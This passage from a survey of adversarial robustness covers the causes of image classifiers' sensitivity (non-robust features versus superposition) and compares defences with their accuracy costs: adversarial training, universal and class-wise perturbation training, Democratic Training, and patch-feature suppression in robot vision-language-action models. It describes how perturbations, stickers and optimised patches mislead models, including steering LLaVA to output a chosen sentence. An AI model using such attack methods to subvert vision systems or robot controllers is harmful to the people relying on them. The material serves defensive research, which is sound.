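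If the measure is right, robustness does not always require less superposition. But the measure depends on how evenly activation is spread over the autoencoder's features, not on the angles between the network's own features, so the count could rise without any increase in overlap. Gorton and Lewis's reconstruction error could also fall even if overlap did not. The two results will be hard to reconcile until researchers can measure overlap in a real network more directly.

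### Is the cause in the data or in the storage?

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to the data, which contain useful but non-robust features. In the superposition account, the cause is how the network stores the features it learns. A feature that would be robust on its own can become easy to alter with small input changes when it shares dimensions with others, so the same feature may be robust in one network and fragile in another.

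The data account predicts that perturbations contain information about real classes, and that altering the training images can make a network more robust without changing its architecture. Ilyas and colleagues found evidence for both predictions. The account doesn't predict what happens when the data stay the same and the network has more room to store its features.

Superposition does make such a prediction, and results from the artificial classification task support it. Superposition also predicts that an attack will disturb unrelated classes in proportion to their overlap, and that some perturbations will work on only one network. Nakkiran's perturbations, which carried no useful information about the classes, worked on only one network. The data account does not explain them, but nobody has shown that they exploit superposition.

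Gorton and Lewis believe superposition can also explain why a network learns about real classes from wrongly labelled adversarial examples, because they see a perturbation as a combination of useful features that interfere with one another. The pentagon suggests this could be only part of the answer. When an attacker raises the readout of feature 1 by 3.236e, feature 1 supplies just e, or 31% of the shift. The rest comes from the other four features, which carry no information about feature 1 on ordinary inputs. A new network trained on such examples could learn a real association from feature 1's share but would learn false ones from the rest. The data account explains the result more directly.

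The two accounts are compatible. The data could supply many weak, non-robust features, and storing them could crowd the network and make its other features easier to change. Elimadi combines the accounts in this way. But a linear classifier with a single score is vulnerable to aligned pixel changes even without superposition, so Stevinson and colleagues call superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability.

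As a third possibility, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that normal training leaves small mixtures of many features in a network's weights, and that adversarial training removes these mixtures through local changes. If so, a network could become more robust without dropping any features. Elimadi's synthetic data cannot show whether this or his own explanation holds for a real classifier, because the 70 features were so weak that dropping them was the obvious solution.

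Several links in the superposition account rest only on experiments with toy models. In these models, researchers have changed the amount of superposition and seen vulnerability change with it, traced the transfer of attacks to a shared arrangement of features, and matched the features lost in adversarial training to a known list of non-robust ones. The evidence for larger networks consists of indirect measures and of correlations in the last layer. Shi and colleagues conclude that it is still unresolved how common the mechanism is in deep networks in general, and whether adversarial examples there depend on it.

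None of these studies tested a trigger that has to work on many inputs. In the linear network of the artificial task, the best perturbation depends only on the original and target classes, so one perturbation could work for every input of a class. In a deep network, the effect of the same pixels varies from image to image. Finding out whether overlapping features make a fixed trigger more effective would take a separate experiment.

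## Reducing the sensitivity and what it costs

A defender can try to reduce the sensitivity whether it comes from the data, the way the network stores features, or both. The aim is to change the network so that a small amount of a class pattern moves the logits less. The most widely used way to do this is adversarial training.

### One step of adversarial training

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, write adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

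minimise over θ: the maximum, over all δ of size at most ε, of loss(f(x + δ), y)

Here θ stands for the weights of the network f, and y is the correct label of the image x. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that most harms the current network, and the outer one is to adjust the weights so that it does less harm. A training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
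2. For each image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and move every pixel value a short way in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut back any change larger than ε, and repeat the second step a few times.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, with the labels unchanged.

A linear classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, shows what this does to the weights. The worst perturbation is known exactly, and the last step changes the weight wᵢ of pixel value xᵢ in proportion to

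(1 − p) × (y xᵢ − ε × sign of wᵢ)

where p is the probability of the correct label under attack. Measure pixel values from their average, and let ε be 8/255, or 0.031. If a pixel is 0.02 brighter than average in one class and 0.02 darker in the other, the second bracket averages −0.011 for a positive weight, so the weight shrinks. If the difference is 0.10 each way, the bracket averages 0.069 and the weight grows. Normal training, with ε at zero, would increase both weights. Adversarial training therefore removes faint cues and keeps strong ones.

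The usual measure of success is robust accuracy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define it as the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run a fixed set of strong attacks called AutoAttack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors.

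*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, measured on 1,000 images with each pixel value changed by up to 4/255.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
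| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

A normally trained network usually has a robust accuracy of about zero, so these are large gains. But even the best of the four fails on more than a third of the images when they are changed in ways a person would hardly notice.

### Why a patch can still work

The limit ε applies to each pixel value separately. A sticker can change a value by as much as 1, which is 64 times the 4/255 used in training. The training step does not prepare the network for changes that large.

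Adversarial training may even keep the features that a patch can exploit. The robust feature in the earlier example depends on ten pixel values with weights of 0.2. Changes of 8/255 barely affect it, but a sticker over those pixel values can change it by up to 2. A photograph of a tennis ball is also strong and legitimate evidence for "tennis ball", and training on faint noise does not train a network to ignore it. This fits Tao and colleagues' finding that natural patch triggers still worked on most images after training against small perturbations.

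In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 76.08% to 29.78%, and a VGG-16's from 78.30% to 46.45%. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) attributes such results to networks giving too much weight to salient local features. A defender can also train on patches, and *IPG* gives an efficient way to generate them. But this is a separate defence, and hardening against one family of natural triggers did little against some of the others.

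An attack on a robust model may also have to be more legible. Wang and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained version of LLaVA, an image-and-text model, to make it produce a chosen sentence. With changes of up to 16/255, the altered pictures seemed to contain parts of that sentence as visible writing. When faint patterns no longer work, the optimiser apparently produces written words instead, which the model still has to be able to read.

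Robust networks also classify unperturbed images differently from the way people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust networks assigned to different classes. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. The four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two networks matches the person on each picture. A better measure comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

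Salvatore and colleagues study the same gap geometrically. Starting from random noise, they generated many images that a network assigned to one class with over 90% confidence, then measured how many directions the images varied in. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. If a class extends in nearly every direction, every image lies close to it. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy rose as the number of directions fell, but even for the most robust networks it remained far higher than for photographs. Apart from a simplified geometric model, this evidence is correlational.

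### The loss of accuracy

If many of the directions that make a network accurate also make it vulnerable, as Jetley and colleagues concluded, reducing the sensitivity should lower accuracy to some extent. In the linear example, the reduction removes the weight from the faint cue, which carries real information about the class.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models to estimate how much clean accuracy is lost. Where there was a published result for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the robust models were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The most robust ImageNet model had a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%, while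 the best ordinary ImageNet model had a clean accuracy of 91.0%. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024. Because Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from published results, other differences in training may account for part of the gap.

Some of the lost accuracy is due to the training method rather than the task. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes variants of adversarial training that gave higher clean and robust accuracy than earlier adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Because the comparison was only with other adversarially trained networks, it doesn't show that a network can be made robust without losing any accuracy.

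### Training against universal perturbations

Defending only against universal perturbations is easier. Universal adversarial training keeps a single perturbation for the whole training set. In each step, it adds the perturbation to a batch and computes one set of gradients, which it uses both to adjust the weights to lower the loss and to adjust the perturbation to raise it. This takes hardly more computation than normal training.

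Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, found that training with one shared perturbation leaves some classes more vulnerable than others. A universal perturbation computed for a normally trained ResNet-18 lowered the network's accuracy on every CIFAR-10 class except "bird". Universal perturbations tend to push pictures towards a dominant label. If this one pushed them towards "bird", it would move pictures of birds further into their own class and do no harm there. Training on it would then do little to protect birds from a perturbation that pushes them towards another class. After training with a shared perturbation, "bird" was among the most vulnerable classes, along with "cat", "deer" and "dog".

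Benz and colleagues therefore keep one perturbation for each labelled class. Images of birds, for example, receive the bird perturbation, which has to make the network classify birds as something else. The rest of the training step stays the same. The table gives the accuracy of wide residual networks on clean images, then under a universal perturbation.

| Perturbations used in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Ten ImageNet classes |
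|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% / 20.2% | 81.9% / 5.4% | 97.6% / 49.6% |
| A new one for every image | 86.8% / 86.1% | 60.5% / 59.8% | Not reported |
| One shared by all images | 94.4% / 89.8% | 76.0% / 71.8% | 89.0% / 81.3% |
| One for each class | 94.9% / 94.8% | 77.1% / 74.0% | 91.0% / 90.4% |

Ordinary adversarial training, in the second row, reduced clean accuracy by 9.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 21.4 on CIFAR-100, with the same architecture throughout. The narrower defence reduced it by 1.3 and 4.8 points, but it also protects against less, since the tests used only universal perturbations. An attacker who supplies the picture knows its label and can therefore use class-wise perturbations, although Benz and colleagues argue that attackers cannot use them because they do not know the label. On the normally trained ResNet-18, such perturbations cut accuracy to around 10% or less in every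 CIFAR-10 class.

### Democratic Training

A defence that computes perturbations for each class becomes laborious when there are 1,000 classes. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, avoid this by looking for an internal sign that all such perturbations might share. They apply the softmax function to a layer's activations, as if these were logits, and compute the entropy of the result. The entropy is low when a few neurons have much larger activations than the rest. For example, four neurons with equal activations give an entropy of 2 bits, which falls to 0.38 bits if one has an activation of 5 and the others have 1.

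In the early layers, entropy was about the same with and without a universal perturbation. In the deep layers, it was clearly lower with the perturbation, and close to the value for the perturbation alone. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the image acts like noise added to the perturbation.

The repair starts with a trained network and at most 5% of the training data. For each clean image, it searches for a small change that lowers the entropy in a deep layer, which requires no target class. It then fine-tunes the network on

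α × loss(low-entropy image, correct label) + (1 − α) × loss(clean image, correct label)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two aims. This resembles adversarial training, except that the inner search lowers entropy instead of raising the loss. To classify the low-entropy images correctly, the network has to rely on many features instead of the few dominant ones.

Across seven image networks, fine-tuning reduced the average attack success rate from 79.4% to 2.8% and raised accuracy on perturbed images from 12.6% to 69.3%. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell by about two percentage points. Although the fine-tuning used only small changes to images, it also reduced the success rate of a visible patch covering 2% of the picture from 60.1% to 1.4%.

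Those rates describe perturbations computed before the repair. When Sun and colleagues computed new ones for six repaired networks, the success rate averaged 23.6% and reached 40.9% on one network. The new rates are a fairer measure of what an attacker with access to the repaired model could achieve, but there is no equivalent figure for the patch. The defence was also weaker against perturbations without a target class, which changed 90.7% of predictions before the repair and 30.0% after it. In the VGG-19 network, these perturbations did not produce a clear drop in entropy, so the search was probably reproducing the wrong effect.

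Sun and colleagues also compared Democratic Training with adversarial fine-tuning. With the same number of search steps and the target class known, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to 16.7% but lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points. TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training, had an attack success rate of 2.2%, about the same as Democratic Training, and higher accuracy on perturbed images (81.6%), but it lowered clean accuracy by 11.0 points.

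### Suppressing a patch feature in a robot's controller

A defender can also intervene while the model runs, without changing its weights. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, tried this on two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The attacker's patch has no target class and is designed only to make the movements wrong.

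The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, switched a patch on and off during simulated tasks, and picked the feature whose activation followed the patch most consistently. They also trained a linear probe to detect the patch from activations no later than the layer they would change. When the probe reports a patch, the defence replaces the activations h with

h − λ × z × d

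where z is the activation of the chosen feature and d is its direction. With λ between 0.2 and 0.3 in the main tests, it removes only part of the feature. The table shows the share of 500 attempts at ten simulated tasks that succeeded. The patch appeared for three or ten short intervals in each attempt.

| Model and patch | No defence | Suppression when detected | Constant suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
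| π0.5, no patch | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| π0.5, 3 intervals | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% |
| π0.5, 10 intervals | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% |
| SmolVLA, no patch | 41.4% | 36.6% | 19.0% |
| SmolVLA, 3 intervals | 18.6% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| SmolVLA, 10 intervals | 6.2% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

Only the gain from 26.0% to 32.4% is large enough to distinguish from chance. When the patch was always in view, the defence lowered π0.5's success from 12.4% to 9.0%, and perfect detection did no better.

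Constant suppression did so much damage that the feature must also carry information the model uses for ordinary movements. Another test supports this. An unoptimised picture of a robot gripper lowered π0.5's success to 4.4% over ten intervals, compared with 26.0% for the optimised patch. The model presumably relies on seeing its own gripper, so a second one misleads it badly. With a probe trained on gripper pictures, the defence raised success to 33.6%. The probe trained on the optimised patch flagged every patch of random noise but only 6% of white patches, so a new kind of patch might escape it.

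### Comparing the costs

The defences differ in what they protect against, so a lower cost does not make one of them better.

| Defence | Loss on ordinary inputs | Extra computation | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 8.5 points on average for ImageNet models | Often 5 to 10 times the cost of normal training | The full training set |
| Class-wise universal training | 1.3 to 6.6 points | Very little | The full training set, with labels |
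| Democratic Training | About 2 points | 19 minutes per network on average, on one graphics processor | Up to 5% of the training data |
| Conditional suppression | None for π0.5, 4.8 points for SmolVLA | Training an autoencoder and a probe | Recordings with and without the patch |

A model can lose particular information with little change in its average accuracy. Switching off CLIP's text-reading heads barely changed its accuracy on ordinary pictures but made it much worse at reading. Adversarial fine-tuning on a narrow data set can do broader damage. Wang and colleagues tested two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, that fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the stronger versions lost little clean accuracy, scoring 74.9% and 70.8% against the original model's 75.5%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the original model scored 70.8% and the fine-tuned versions scored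 19.8% and 23.7%.

### What more varied data could do

Wang and colleagues suspect that this fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet because ImageNet's images are not varied enough. Going by the weight formula above, more variety could help. Suppose that, for some pixel pattern, y xᵢ averages 0.10 by accident in one collection of photographs and zero in four others of the same size. Adversarial training on the first collection alone increases the pattern's weight. Over all five collections the average is 0.02, which is below ε, so the weight shrinks. A property that really belongs to the class would keep its average in every collection.

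The largest test is ΔCLIP, which Wang and colleagues trained adversarially from the start on about a billion images from the web. Without training on ImageNet's labels, it reached 74.8% clean and 60.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. An ordinary CLIP model had 76.6% and 0%, and the better of the two fine-tuned models had a robust accuracy of 42.5%. On photographs of car models, ΔCLIP's robust accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 12.7% for the next best model. On satellite pictures, however, its robust accuracy was 5.0%, below FARE's 11.1%, and its clean accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for ordinary CLIP.

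ΔCLIP is also larger than the models it was compared with, and it was trained for much longer and with extra generated captions. The results therefore show what the whole recipe can do, but not how much of the gain comes from the variety of the training images. Measuring that would require two networks of the same size, trained for equally long on equally many images, that differ only in how varied those images are.

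Generated images are an easier way to add variety to the training data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that images from diffusion models substantially improve adversarial training, and that using the diffusion model's internal features as an additional training signal improves it further on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

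Without adversarial training, more data seems to help only slightly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks included patterned masks, colour changes and image corruptions, but none used gradients. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the attacks' success rate. However, larger data sets are usually paired with larger models, and when the researchers separated the two effects, the drop associated with data shrank to 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in model size. The attacks had their lowest success rate, 10.3%, against a model trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images came close to that rate.

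Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50s on pictures covered with coloured geometric masks. The networks then handled masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not masks in colours missing from the training pictures.
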